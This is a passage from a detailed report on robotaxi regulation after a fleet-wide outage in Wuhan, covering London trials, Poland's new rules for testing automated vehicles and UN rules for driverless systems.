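The Wuhan outage therefore probably had little effect on public launch dates in 2026, because Baidu and its competitors were all waiting for permits. Any effect on Baidu would be easier to see in 2027, if Waymo and Wayve receive driverless permits and Baidu, with a comparable application, does not.

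### What the operators say about a lost connection

In their statements at the London launches, the companies gave little detail about what would happen in an outage. When the tests in Brent began, Freenow's chief executive, Thomas Zimmermann, spoke about supporting London's professional drivers and encouraging people to share rides instead of using private cars. His statement, quoted in IT之家's *百度萝卜快跑启动英国伦敦Robotaxi车辆测试，2027年搭载公众乘客* (2026), does not mention Wuhan. In its announcement, Wayve calls safety a top priority and refers to guidelines that every automated car on Uber's app must meet.

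Before the outage, Waymo assured Senator Markey that a car out of contact can drive on to a suitable stopping place, but this concerned its American service. Such a place may be harder to find on a London street with parked cars on both sides and a bus behind.

For now, safety drivers can handle most of this. If Wayve's 12 cars all lost their connection at once, their safety drivers could take the wheel, tell the passengers what was happening and drive on. This would spare passengers the wait for rescue that people had in Wuhan, provided the steering and brakes still respond to a person when the automated driving system has failed.

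The same arrangement means that a smooth year in London or Zagreb will be little evidence of how the cars would cope alone. A driver who takes over within seconds of a lost connection prevents a traffic jam, but then nobody can see where the car would have stopped. Operators could find out while they still have drivers on board by cutting the connection to all their test cars at once on a quiet night. The drivers would let each car finish its manoeuvre and take over only if it became dangerous.

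## Poland's new rules for tests on public roads, 2025 to 2026

Companies have been able to apply to test self-driving cars on Polish public roads since 2018. Few obtained a permit, and in November 2025, four months before the Wuhan outage, parliament settled the main content of new rules. These took effect in June 2026, twelve weeks after the outage. They contain almost nothing about the backend, but their most important safeguard, a person in every car who can take over, would have prevented much of what happened in Wuhan.

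### Why the 2018 rules were little used

Under the old rules, a company needed a permit from the authority that managed traffic on each road it wanted to use. This could be the national roads directorate, the marshal of a voivodeship (one of Poland's 16 provinces) or the head of a local council. The infrastructure ministry counted 397 traffic authorities in its impact assessment for the reform (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, *Ocena skutków regulacji*, 2025). A route that left a national road for a city street could require permits from two of them, and probably few employed anyone who could assess an automated driving system.

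If even one owner of land next to the route objected to a test, the authority had to reject the application, even if the paperwork was complete and the car met the highest standards. The law set no criteria for an objection, so the owner of an empty meadow could stop a test. Karolina Krawczyk, a lawyer at the Warsaw firm Wardyński & Partners, criticised this in the In Principle article *Green light for autonomous vehicles in Poland?*. She pointed out that neighbours had no such right against car rallies, where people drive much faster.

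The law was also vague about safety because it set no technical standards for the cars. In Krawczyk's view, this gave the authorities too much discretion and left companies unsure what they had to prove.

The explanatory memorandum to the new bill, Sejm's *Uzasadnienie* (2025), cites the "very small number" of permits as evidence that the old rules held the technology back, but gives no figure. Although few permits could also mean that few companies wanted to test in Poland, Polish manufacturers and research bodies had complained to the ministry that they could not test their newest technology on the country's roads. The landowners' veto alone could explain much of the low number, since any reasonably long route passes many plots.

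### From the first draft to the regulation of June 2026

The reform took about a year and a half. The first draft, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2024), dated 3 December 2024, limited permits to one year and required the organiser (the legal term for whoever runs the tests) to state that the tests would not hinder traffic. The draft of 19 May 2025, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2025), still contained that requirement. The final Act allows permits of up to three years and requires the organiser to rule out only a "serious disruption" of traffic.

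The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed a first version in September 2025, but the president vetoed it on 7 November. Deputies quickly resubmitted the bill without the provisions the president had questioned. The second version became the Act of 21 November 2025.

The official journal published the amending act on 23 December 2025 as item 1843 (Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2025)). The testing rules took effect on 24 June 2026, and some related changes to vehicle registration followed on 5 July. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2026) had planned for the accompanying regulation to take effect on 24 June too. The final text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie prac badawczych nad pojazdami zautomatyzowanymi* (2026), is dated 25 June, was published on 29 June as item 858 and took effect the next day. For six days, companies could apply under the new law but had no official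 form for doing so.

The ministry issued a separate regulation on fees on the same day. The Wuhan outage could plausibly have influenced only these two regulations in the package, because parliament had passed the Act four months before the outage. Neither regulation mentions Wuhan or shows any sign of its influence. The Act lets the minister decide only on the forms, the recorder in the car and the fees, so parliament would have had to change the Act before the minister could issue a rule on lost connections.

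The reform repealed the Road Traffic Law's definition of an autonomous vehicle (Article 65k) and rewrote the next three articles. Article 65l now covers permits, Article 65m covers refusals, inspections and revocations, and Article 65n lists the organiser's duties. The National Research Coordinator (KKPB) issues all permits. The director of the Motor Transport Institute (ITS) holds the post because, according to the Sejm memorandum, it needs specialist knowledge that road authorities lack. The infrastructure minister supervises the KKPB and hears appeals. Landowners have lost their veto, and the KKPB informs residents through its website instead of consulting them.

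### Ten Level 4 cars in one voivodeship

The legal basis for testing Level 4 cars is the Act, in the version given in Kancelaria Sejmu's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2025). Connected Automated Driving's *Poland*, an English summary on a European information site, is useful for practical matters but differs from the Act in a few places. According to this summary, a foreign company needs a Polish branch or a cross-border testing arrangement, and must submit everything in Polish or with a sworn translation. A company testing such cars may use them only for research and development and may not resell them.

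The company has to declare the cars' level of automation. An annex to the Act describes Level 4 as a car whose driver need not watch the road but must take over when the system signals, which is roughly Level 3 on SAE International's scale. A robotaxi that needs nobody to take over is more automated than the annex's Level 4 but does not reach Level 5, so the company would presumably tick 4 and explain the details in the box for describing the system. The choice has little practical effect, because a test at any level from 3 upwards needs a permit and a person in the car.

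Before its cars go on public roads, the company must run simulations and then physical trials on a test track or a closed road. It declares that it has done so for each of the ten cars. The Act does not specify a distance, a list of situations or a pass mark, but the KKPB must check whether the declaration is true.

The next document is a hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers list what could go wrong if a system malfunctions, such as the brakes engaging at speed without reason. They rate each case by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in such a situation and how well those involved could still control it. The ratings determine how strict the system's safety requirements must be. The method is well established but covers only faults. A car can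 also misjudge an unusual scene when every component works as designed. Engineers use a different standard, ISO 21448, for that risk, and the Act does not require it.

The company also needs ordinary third-party motor insurance for each car and must show that it has paid the premium. The policy also covers the person in the car who can take control. If a test car injures someone or damages property, its holder is generally liable even if not at fault.

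The company submits four declarations with its application, covering the cars' technical condition, the simulations and track trials, the recorder, and the absence of danger or serious disruption to traffic. Under the Act, only the first two are made under penalty of perjury, although Connected Automated Driving writes that all four are. For the technical condition, the company can submit an expert's opinion instead. The declaration about traffic, which matters most for an outage, carries no such penalty, but the KKPB must revoke a permit if the company gave false information in its application.

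The Act caps the permit fee at PLN 20,000 for one voivodeship and PLN 40,000 for two to five, and one permit can cover at most five. The actual fees, set out in Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie opłat za wydanie oraz zmianę zezwolenia* (2026), are well below both limits.

| Part of the fee | Tariff | Ten Level 4 cars, one voivodeship, three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | PLN 1,000 per voivodeship | PLN 1,000 |
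| Area | PLN 2,500 for roads under up to 10 traffic authorities, 5,000 for 11 to 20, 7,000 for more | PLN 2,500 to 7,000 |
| Duration | PLN 250 for each year begun | PLN 750 |
| Cars | PLN 100 per car up to Level 4, 150 at Level 5, at most 1,000 in total | PLN 1,000 |
| Total | | PLN 5,250 to 9,750 |

The permit fee is roughly €1,200 to €2,300 in total. Ten Level 4 cars already reach the limit for the part of the fee based on fleet size, so a permit for a hundred would cost no more. A large fleet takes more work to assess, so the limit looks like an oversight, or perhaps a sign that nobody expected large fleets. The KKPB refunds 70% of the fee if it refuses the permit.

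The KKPB normally has one month to decide, or two if the case is especially complicated. These limits come from the general code of administrative procedure. If the KKPB takes longer, the company can complain and eventually go to court. The KKPB must refuse an application if information or documents are missing, or if it finds that the tests will endanger road safety or seriously disrupt traffic, whatever the company has declared. Once it grants a permit, it informs the regional police and fire commanders and the traffic authorities along the route. The police in this example would therefore know about the ten cars in advance. The application form has fields for postal and electronic addresses but not for a telephone number.

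The permit can run for up to 36 months. The company must announce the start of its tests at least seven days ahead. It can later replace or add up to seven cars without a fee or a new decision, if it gives another seven days' notice and submits the relevant documents. The fleet could therefore grow from ten cars to 17 under the same permit.

### The person in the car and the recorder

Article 65n requires a person with the right driving licence inside each car during tests. This person counts as the driver and must have control of the car or be able to take it at any moment. Staff in a control room or in a car following behind cannot replace them. The rule applies even to Level 5 cars, which the annex describes as needing no driver. The Act requires no qualification beyond the licence, such as training in how to react when the system fails.

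The Act exempts fully automated vehicles from the ordinary rule that a driver must have a good view and be able to steer and brake easily. But someone must still be able to take control at any moment, so a car without a steering wheel would be hard to test in Poland for now.

A recorder must film the road ahead and behind through lenses with a horizontal angle of at least 120 degrees. It must also film the driver and the dashboard, and record the car's spoken messages and conversations about the test. The video must be at least 1280 by 720 pixels and 20 frames a second. The recorder must run continuously, even while the car is stationary, and must survive a power failure. It may overwrite the footage after 24 hours unless there has been an accident.

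Article 65n requires the company to record accidents, keep the recordings for 12 months and pass them to the KKPB with a description, the time and the place. Connected Automated Driving writes that every incident or accident must be reported to the KKPB immediately, but the article sets no deadline and does not mention incidents. The Polish word for accident, *wypadek*, usually means a crash in which somebody is hurt, not one that causes only material damage. If the KKPB reads it that way, the company may not have to report a rear-end collision in which nobody is hurt.

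The company must describe incidents in its final report, which is due within 30 days after the tests end or the permit expires. For each incident, the form in Dziennik Ustaw requires the car's prior state, how the system and the driver reacted, whether anyone called the emergency services and the probable cause. This information would be very useful, but it may come late. If all ten cars stopped in the second month of a three-year test and nobody was hurt, the company could wait almost three years before describing the incident. It may also leave out trade secrets, which could include details of its software.

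The KKPB must inspect the tests at least once while the permit is valid and may send an observer with three days' notice. A company that breaks the conditions of its permit faces a fine of PLN 20,000 to 100,000. The fine for testing without a permit is PLN 100,000 to 200,000.

### If all ten cars lost their backend

As in Wayve's London cars, the person on board solves the longest-lasting problem from Wuhan, because ten people could drive the ten cars out of the lane, provided the cars allow manual driving. The number of drivers also grows with the fleet, so a hundred cars would have a hundred drivers, while a control room has a fixed number of staff.

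A driver is less useful in the first few seconds after a failure. If a test car loses its connection and brakes hard on a fast road, the driver may need a moment to understand why and override it, which is long enough for a rear-end collision like those in Wuhan. A driver who has not watched the road for an hour, as the annex's description of Level 4 allows, will need longer. For a test, the requirement to be able to take over "at any moment" should prevail over that description, but the company has to keep its drivers attentive.

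The declaration about serious disruption is much weaker protection. The company has to confirm that its tests will not cause serious disruption, but it does not have to show how it has ruled this out. Server failures are rare, so a company could sign in good faith without having thought about one. The Act also does not define "serious disruption". A hundred cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads would surely qualify and one car at the kerb would not, but ten cars stopped for two minutes in ten different streets could go either way.

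The KKPB can reject the promise only if it finds that the tests *will* cause danger or serious disruption, which is hard to establish for a fault that may never occur. In practice, its questions before the decision are probably more useful than its power to refuse.

The penalties after an outage are also oddly drafted. The KKPB must revoke the permit after an incident that endangers life, health or very valuable property, if the incident resulted from circumstances that the organiser could influence or accepted. If cars stopped in the fast lane because of the company's own server, the incident would probably meet this test. If a mobile network had failed, the company could argue that it had no influence over the network, and the KKPB could answer that the company did influence where its cars stopped. The comparable ground for suspension, the milder measure, requires gross negligence. The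 company could therefore lose its permit over an ordinary mistake, while the KKPB would struggle to justify suspending the permit for a few weeks.

If the ten cars blocked traffic without endangering anyone, neither ground would apply. The company promised in its application to avoid serious disruption, but the Act does not list such disruption as a reason to revoke or suspend a permit. In Switzerland, serious obstruction of traffic can be enough for a suspension.

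### The backend, the radio link and the fleet

The Act does not require a stable radio link or a backup for the control centre. It does not specify what a car must do when it loses its connection, or where it should stop. European type approval would not necessarily fill this gap, because the tests are meant for functions that the approval does not cover.

The closest provisions concern cybersecurity. Test cars and their systems must have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and the organiser must protect them from unauthorised access, especially through the internet. This protection extends to other systems under test, which could include a backend if it is part of the research. But it is aimed at intruders rather than at faults such as a server crashing by itself, and a fault of that kind probably caused the Wuhan outage.

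The hazard analysis covers a little more. A lost connection that makes a car brake in the middle of a road can injure people, so a careful engineer would include it under ISO 26262. But the standard is about systems in the vehicle, not data centres. It also deals with harm to people, so an hour-long traffic jam without injuries would hardly count. And an engineer who examines one car's braking has no particular reason to consider what happens if the other nine brake at the same time.

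The Act gives companies some incentive to leave hazards out of their hazard analyses, because the KKPB must revoke a permit if a company does not follow its own analysis. For example, a company that promises its cars will pull over after losing their connection is bound by that promise, but it can avoid the obligation by leaving the subject out. The KKPB is supposed to prevent such omissions by judging whether the analysis is complete and suits the planned tests. However, a missing analysis is an express reason for refusing a permit, but a weak one is not. To refuse a permit over this omission, the KKPB would have to argue that an analysis without this hazard is not a proper analysis, or that the tests are dangerous.

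The Act does not cover several cars stopping at once. There is no limit on the number of cars per permit or on how many may be on the road at the same time, and the application form has no question about how many depend on one server. When Ministerstwo Infrastruktury prepared the reform in 2025, it expected Polish rules to become comparable to the highest safety standards abroad. That description is fair for a single test car with a driver on board but too generous for a fleet that has lost its control centre, though few of the European rules for regular services cover that case much better.

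The evidence from an outage could also disappear quickly. A recorder in one of the ten cars would capture the dashboard message, the spoken announcement and the driver's reaction, which is better evidence than the passengers' recollections that outsiders have had to use for Wuhan. But if nobody was hurt, the recorder could start overwriting the footage after 24 hours. The KKPB might therefore have only a day to learn of the outage and request the recordings, and the Act does not require the company to notify the KKPB. The recorder also does not have to log the state of the connection, so the footage might show that a car had stopped but not why.

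The KKPB could close most of these gaps without a new law. Each permit sets the conditions for the tests, and according to the Sejm memorandum these may vary with the planned work. A permit for ten cars could require the company to report any simultaneous stop the same day, keep the footage for a month and give the police a staffed telephone number. It could also require a trial in which the company cuts the connection to all ten cars at once. The company has to use a test track anyway, so this would probably add little cost. A company might dispute whether the Act allows such conditions, but they are closely tied to road safety and to the promise not to disrupt traffic. A company that accepted the conditions and then broke them would risk a fine and the loss of its permit.

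### Permits so far

It is unclear which companies hold permits under the new rules. Connected Automated Driving describes a public register that users can download as a table or query by computer, but names no permit holders. No company is known to have announced a permit by early December 2026. The register may still have entries, since a small research project might not issue a press release.

*Samochody bez kierowców wyjadą na polskie drogi. Prawo już na to pozwala* ("Cars without drivers will take to Polish roads. The law already allows it"; Wróblewski, 2026) reported on 2 July that the first test vehicles could appear in September, under observation by ITS. The headline is wrong about the drivers, but September was realistic. A company that applied on 30 June, the first day an official form was available, could expect a decision by the end of July, or by the end of August in a complicated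 case. With seven days' notice, it could have started in August or September. It is not known whether any company did.

Permits issued under the 2018 rules remain valid until they expire, and the old rules still apply to tests under those permits and to applications that were pending on 24 June. A self-driving car on a Polish road would therefore not by itself prove that the KKPB had issued a permit.

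The Act requires the register to contain the organiser's name and the period, area, purpose and scope of the tests, but not the conditions attached to a permit. Even a complete register would not show residents how the KKPB treats a lost connection or what the ten cars must do when the backend fails.

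## What a paid robotaxi service in Poland would still need

No company is known to have set a date for a robotaxi service in a Polish city, and Polish law does not yet allow one without a driver. The permits available since June 2026 cover only research and development. Parliament would have to change several laws before a company could sell driverless rides, and no bill or ministry timetable for this is known.

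### A law for cars without drivers

Polish traffic law assumes that a moving vehicle has a driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that binds Poland, assumed the same until an amendment took effect in July 2022. The amendment allows an automated driving system to take the driver's place if it meets the technical rules for vehicles and complies with a national law on how such vehicles operate. EU type approval provides the technical rules, but Poland's only rules on operation cover tests, and they require a person in the car who can take over.

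A new law would have to reassign everything a driver is now responsible for, from paying a speeding fine to putting out a warning triangle. *Pojazdy autonomiczne* (2026), a report by the Polish leasing company EFL, predicts changes to both traffic and insurance law, but it wrongly describes the new testing Act as covering only Level 3.

A company could try to avoid the wait as Wayve did in London, by putting a licensed driver in each car and running it as an ordinary taxi. According to Connected Automated Driving, systems up to Level 2 need no test permit in Poland. But makers design robotaxis to drive without a human driver, so the company would have to convince the authorities that its system only assists the driver and get it approved on that basis. That would be awkward if the company were also advertising the car as a robotaxi.

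Vehicle approval is the step that needs the least from Polish lawmakers, because a type approval from another EU country, such as Germany, is also valid in Poland. But approval does not give the owner the right to operate the car without a driver. Tesla plans to start selling its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to outside buyers before the end of 2026, according to Benchmark.pl's *Cybercab bez kierownicy trafi do klientów jeszcze w 2026 r* (2026). Even with European approval, a Polish taxi firm could not use one commercially.

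### Taxi licences, liability and supervision

The Road Transport Act governs taxis in Poland. A firm that carries passengers needs a taxi licence from the local authority, and an app that arranges rides, such as Uber or Bolt, needs a separate intermediary licence. Much of this system consists of checks on drivers, who must have no convictions for certain crimes and must pass medical and psychological examinations. Since June 2024 they have also needed a Polish driving licence.

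An automated driving system cannot meet these conditions. Parliament could exempt robotaxis from them, but passengers would then learn very little from the licence. It would make more sense to replace the checks on drivers with checks on the staff who supervise the cars.

Liability rules already work fairly well for some accidents. As with test cars, the holder generally has to pay even if not at fault, so a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi could claim from the company that holds the car without proving a software error. When two vehicles collide, though, claims between their holders depend on fault. If the robotaxi braked for no reason, the other vehicle's holder would have to show who was to blame for the computer's action. According to EFL, this could be the robotaxi's holder, its operator, the manufacturer, the author of the software or even the public authority that approved the requirements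 for the software.

A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, should help because it treats software as a product. It covers injuries and property damage, so a passenger stuck in a stopped car for two hours but unharmed would have to rely on the contract with the taxi company. A Polish law could set fixed compensation for such cases, much as airlines owe fixed sums for long delays.

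The missing legal duty most relevant to an outage is supervision of the fleet. No Polish law requires a robotaxi company to staff a control room, answer its passengers within a certain time or clear its cars from the road. Parliament could copy these duties from Germany or Switzerland, but it would have to write its own rule for fleet-wide stops. Without a supervision duty, a city considering a taxi licence application would have no obvious reason to ask how many operators work at night.

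Poland's automated buses offer little guidance for a paid robotaxi service. According to EFL, a minibus in Gdańsk took passengers to the zoo and around a cemetery. Another, the Blees BB-1, ran on a university campus in Gliwice and later in a cemetery in Wrocław. The organisers reduced the risk by choosing quiet places, which is sensible for an early test. But a taxi has to take passengers where they want to go, and running a single minibus cannot show whether a control room could handle a hundred cars.

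The reform of the testing rules took almost 19 months from first draft to taking effect. If the government published a draft law on commercial services in January 2027 and it moved at the same speed, it would take effect in the summer of 2028. That may be optimistic, since the law would have to cover much more than the testing reform did, and the president vetoed the first version of that reform.

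### Plans without a Polish date

Uber, Bolt and Freenow already run ordinary taxi apps in Poland, so they could offer robotaxis to many customers soon after the law allowed it. No taxi app, Chinese supplier or city government is known to have announced a robotaxi service in Warsaw, Kraków, Gdańsk or Katowice.

Bolt, an Estonian company, has the largest Europe-wide plans. It wants 100,000 driverless vehicles on its platform by 2035 and intended to begin large-scale deployment in 2026 with the carmaker Stellantis, according to TaxiPoint's *We've heard Uber's autonomous vehicle roadmap, but what is Bolt's 2026 plan?*. Bolt also has an agreement with Pony.ai. The Brussels Times' *Self-driving taxis to trial in Europe. Is Belgium prepared?* reported that pilots would start in 2026 and that Bolt aimed for a fully driverless service in the EU within a year of the first deployments.

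In September 2026 Bolt added a third partner, the American carmaker Lucid. The two companies plan to deploy at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, and Bolt would own and operate them. The Spider's Web article *Wsiadasz do Bolta, a tam nie ma kierowcy. Nowa rzeczywistość w Europie* (2026) ("You get into a Bolt and there is no driver. A new reality in Europe") notes that the announcement gives no start date, even an approximate one, and the article names no Polish city.

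The plan also depends on a change in EU law. The current limit is 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, so registering all 25,000 Lucids would take 17 years if they were of one type. Bolt is presumably counting on the European Commission to lift the limit. Until then, the 25,000 figure is a better indication of Bolt's ambitions than of when someone in Kraków will be able to order a robotaxi.

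A firm commitment would name a city, a supplier and at least the quarter in which the service would start. Waymo gave that much detail for London and still missed its date, so a similar Polish announcement would deserve some caution while the law remained unchanged.

### The case for moving faster

The Union of Entrepreneurs and Employers (ZPP), a business organisation, makes the fullest Polish argument for introducing automated vehicles quickly. Its *Transformacja w kierunku autonomicznego transportu w Polsce* (2025) argues that they would make roads safer, give more people access to transport and attract investment.

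Safety is the strongest of these arguments. In 2025 Poland had 20,925 road accidents, which killed 1,660 people and injured 24,590, according to police figures in eGospodarka.pl. ZPP attributes about 94% of serious accidents to human error and points out that computers do not drink or fall asleep. Jakub Faryś of the Polish Automotive Industry Association makes a related argument in a September interview that Polskie Radio titled "The algorithm will force people to drive lawfully". That is plausible for speeding, but computers also make mistakes, including unlawful ones such as stopping in the fast lane of an expressway.

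Marcin Ślęzak, head of the Motor Transport Institute (ITS), expects automated vehicles to cut accidents by about 30%, TVP Info reported. Based on 2025 figures, that would mean about 6,300 fewer accidents a year. But much of Poland's traffic would have to be automated to achieve this, and a first taxi service would have a much smaller effect.

**Illustration 4: the safety gain from a small fleet (invented fleets, American crash rates).** EFL cites 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.78 for human drivers. Wayve had twelve robotaxis at its London launch. If each car drove 200 km a day, a fleet of that size would cover about 876,000 km, or 544,000 miles, in a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 1.5 injury crashes and Waymo's cars 0.2, so the fleet would prevent roughly one a year. A fleet of 1,000 would prevent just over 100.

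Starting a small service a year earlier would directly improve road safety in Poland very little. The better safety argument for an early start is that a large fleet has to begin as a small one, so delaying the start may also delay the larger benefits.

ZPP also cites Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. The company's later history weakens the example. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, four months before the ZPP report came out.

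ZPP argues that robotaxis would let blind, disabled and older people travel independently. A robotaxi could be a great help to someone who cannot drive, especially in a small town with few buses. But a passenger who needs help getting a wheelchair into the car may be worse off without a driver. ZPP's figure of 4.4 million more disabled people at work in the United States comes from a scenario that assumes a 15% rise in their participation in the labour market.

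The economic argument is partly about keeping research in Poland. EFL reports that experts saw the testing Act as the last chance to stop such projects from leaving the country. ZPP points to more than $100 billion of investment in automated driving worldwide since 2010 and presents Germany as a country that acted early, with a law in 2021. That clear law probably helped Munich attract Uber and Momenta, but more than five years after parliament passed it, the cars there still have an operator on board. A Polish law could therefore attract companies without leading to driverless taxis soon afterwards.

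### The case for caution and what Poles think

Ślęzak supports the technology but warned that even an attentive driver who expects to take over needs about ten seconds on average to regain proper control of a car. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 140 metres in that time. A distracted driver needs about three or four times as long, during which the car travels more than 400 metres. Safety drivers in a paid service would face the same delay.

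EFL is also cautious because it thinks Poland needs precise maps, fast 5G coverage and roadside equipment that communicates with the cars. It thinks the roadside sensors alone could cost billions of zlotys. This probably overstates what a taxi service requires, because robotaxis elsewhere already make their driving decisions with onboard equipment. Relying heavily on 5G could also make a mass outage more likely.

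Poles are divided on automated vehicles. In November 2024, researchers from Nicolaus Copernicus University, two institutes of the Łukasiewicz Research Network and the University of Warsaw surveyed 1,057 adults online. Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *What Influences Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles?* reports that 35% had a positive view of the vehicles, 34% had a negative view and 31% had no clear opinion. Only 58% had heard of such vehicles before, but 69% gave a positive or negative opinion, so at least 11% were judging something they had just learned about. Those opinions may change easily.

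According to EFL, 58% of participants feared that the cars would not cope with difficult situations on Polish roads, and 53% feared losing control of the vehicle completely.

eGospodarka.pl reports that 65% of people fear handing control to a machine, but it is unclear which survey this comes from, how many people took part or how the question was worded. The article may have misread the 2024 survey by counting undecided people as frightened, because the 34% with a negative view and the 31% without a clear opinion add up to 65%. The match could also be a coincidence, but 53% is the better figure for fear of losing control because its source is known.

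People in the survey were more willing to use automated vehicles if they expected them to be useful and easy to use, and the chance to try one first also mattered. Fear of technology did not lead directly to rejection, and concern about privacy had no significant link with acceptance. Nauka w Polsce's *Zaufasz autu bez kierowcy?* (2026) ("Will you trust a car without a driver?") concludes that cities and manufacturers should begin with well-supervised pilots, such as automated buses on short routes. It also notes that most participants had never ridden in a fully automated vehicle, and that the survey shows correlations rather than causes.

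Pilots are a reasonable way to start, but the familiarity they create may not be enough to win public trust. EFL cites figures from the United States, where robotaxis are already in service, showing that only 13% of people trusted automated vehicles in 2025 and 61% were afraid of them. It adds that attitudes had worsened over five years. Most Americans have probably never ridden in a robotaxi, so they may be reacting to news reports of crashes and breakdowns.

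No known survey shows whether the Wuhan outage changed Polish opinion, and the 2024 study predates it. In June 2026, the polling institute IBRiS surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone about AI in cars for the leasing company Santander Consumer Multirent. Gość Niedzielny's *AI w polskich samochodach. Czego oczekują Polacy?* (2026) reports that 28% did not want to use AI while driving. The most popular function, chosen by 38%, was a system that monitors the driver's condition and reacts to danger. These answers concern AI that assists a human driver, so they are weak evidence of whether the same people would ride in a driverless taxi.

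## What regulators in Europe did after the outage

No known measure by a European authority between April and December 2026 cites the Wuhan outage. Experts working on the United Nations' vehicle rules took up the same weakness, that a car can lose the remote support it relies on, but the summaries of their papers do not mention Wuhan. Governments had planned most of the other changes before 31 March.

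This silence is stronger evidence for some authorities than for others. The website GlobalAutoRegs summarises dozens of the UN experts' papers on vehicle rules from April to November, and neither Wuhan nor Baidu appears in the summaries. That is fairly good evidence that the outage was not a formal topic for the experts. National ministries and licensing offices publish much less of their work, so an official may have questioned Baidu in private, answered a member of parliament or added a condition to a permit without press coverage.

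| Authority | Main step, April to December 2026 | Link to the outage |
|---|---|---|
| WP.29, the UN's vehicle-rules forum | Adopted rules for automated driving systems in June | Planned earlier |
| WP.29's expert group | Took up missing remote support and stopping places | Same weakness, no known mention of Wuhan |
| European Commission | No known change to the series limit for robotaxis | None known |
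| Britain's Department for Transport | Opened the passenger permit scheme in May | Planned earlier |
| Transport for London (TfL) | Approved up to 15 Wayve cars with licensed drivers in August | None known |
| Germany's transport ministry and Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) | No new rule known; Momenta opened its Munich trial under a KBA test permit | None known |
| Switzerland's roads office, ASTRA | No new rule known | None known |
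| Poland's infrastructure ministry and KKPB | Put the new testing rules into effect in June | Planned earlier |

### A UN regulation that was almost finished

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026, twelve weeks after the outage, it adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

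The rules come in two versions with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Countries that use type approval can apply UN Regulation No. 185 and recognise each other's approvals. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries to write into their own laws.

The drafters had finished most of the text before the outage. Their working party adopted a draft at its meeting of 19 to 23 January, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. By mid-March the main open points were some provisions in square brackets, which mark wording that is not yet final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* lists the changes between April and June, which mostly corrected paragraph numbers, references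 and punctuation. A few concerned data recording and fallback, which is how the car responds when it cannot continue. In May the working party found that the expert group had left out some changes agreed earlier, and revised the text again.

One amendment from June is relevant to an outage. It concerns how a manufacturer describes the system's response to failures, such as using backup components or switching off automated functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The wording covers failures of every kind, so it is weak evidence that the amendment was a response to Wuhan.

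The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the shared method as a way to build trust and spare manufacturers a patchwork of national rules. The method also has an advantage for fleet-wide failures, because a safety case can cover the servers that a thousand cars share, while a track test usually examines one car. However, the safety case will cover those servers only if the manufacturer includes them or the assessor asks about them.

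The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so no robotaxi in Europe had to comply with it in 2026.

### When remote support does not arrive

Four weeks after the outage, the UN experts met to finish their draft and list topics for a second phase. The list included remote assistance and connectivity, which the first version does not address, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Both are central to what probably went wrong in Wuhan. But governments expected to vote in June, which left little time for a new chapter, and the list might have been the same without the outage.

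According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft referred to remote activities 19 times but defined only "remote termination", in which someone outside the car disables its automated driving functions until further notice. This is useful if a car turns out to be dangerous, but one wrong command could also stop a whole fleet.

In October, Britain submitted a paper to the group's meeting in Sydney that sorted remote support into remote termination, fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. Britain proposed that the group first agree on these categories and their definitions, without adding any requirements. The group might then develop rules on how a car must perform when expected remote support does not arrive.

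This is the closest any European government is known to have come to proposing an international rule for the loss of a control centre. Such a rule would suit the outages in both San Francisco and Wuhan, but the paper only suggests that one might follow. As summarised, the paper also concerns how the driving system performs, so the rule might not cover a fleet-wide stop.

The second-phase group meets for the first time from 7 to 11 December in The Hague. It decides by consensus and must deliver its draft proposals by January 2029. The first version took about a year to get from the working party's vote to the end of the objection period. If the group takes until its deadline and adoption again takes about a year, a new requirement would take effect around January 2030, almost four years after the outage. The experts could finish sooner, but a European city that wants protection in 2027 will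 have to get it from national law or permit conditions.

### Stopping places and incident reports

The UN experts have also discussed where a car should stop. The UN text calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition", its equivalent of the minimal risk condition. In October, Canada proposed that the rules on the safety case refer to "possible vehicle resting positions" and give the lane, the shoulder and a parking space as examples. The system would also have to select a mitigated risk condition, in addition to trying to reach it. That would at least make manufacturers write down when their cars stop in the lane, and an assessor could then ask why.

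In July, however, the group removed a passage about the chosen stopping place from the guidance it was writing on when a car has failed to reach a mitigated risk condition. Under the revised text, a car has failed if it does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The group deferred to the second phase the question of whether the stopping place could have contributed to a later collision.

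That question describes what happened on Wuhan's ring roads, where vehicles reportedly ran into stopped robotaxis from behind. Under the July text, a car that loses its connection and stops in its lane has apparently not failed if the manufacturer's safety case says it will do so, even if a lorry hits it a minute later. The collision might still have to be reported if it was serious enough. The experts had good reason to postpone the point, because blame can be hard to divide between the robotaxi and the driver behind. But postponing it leaves the first guidance weakest on this type of collision, where Wuhan's experience would have been most useful.

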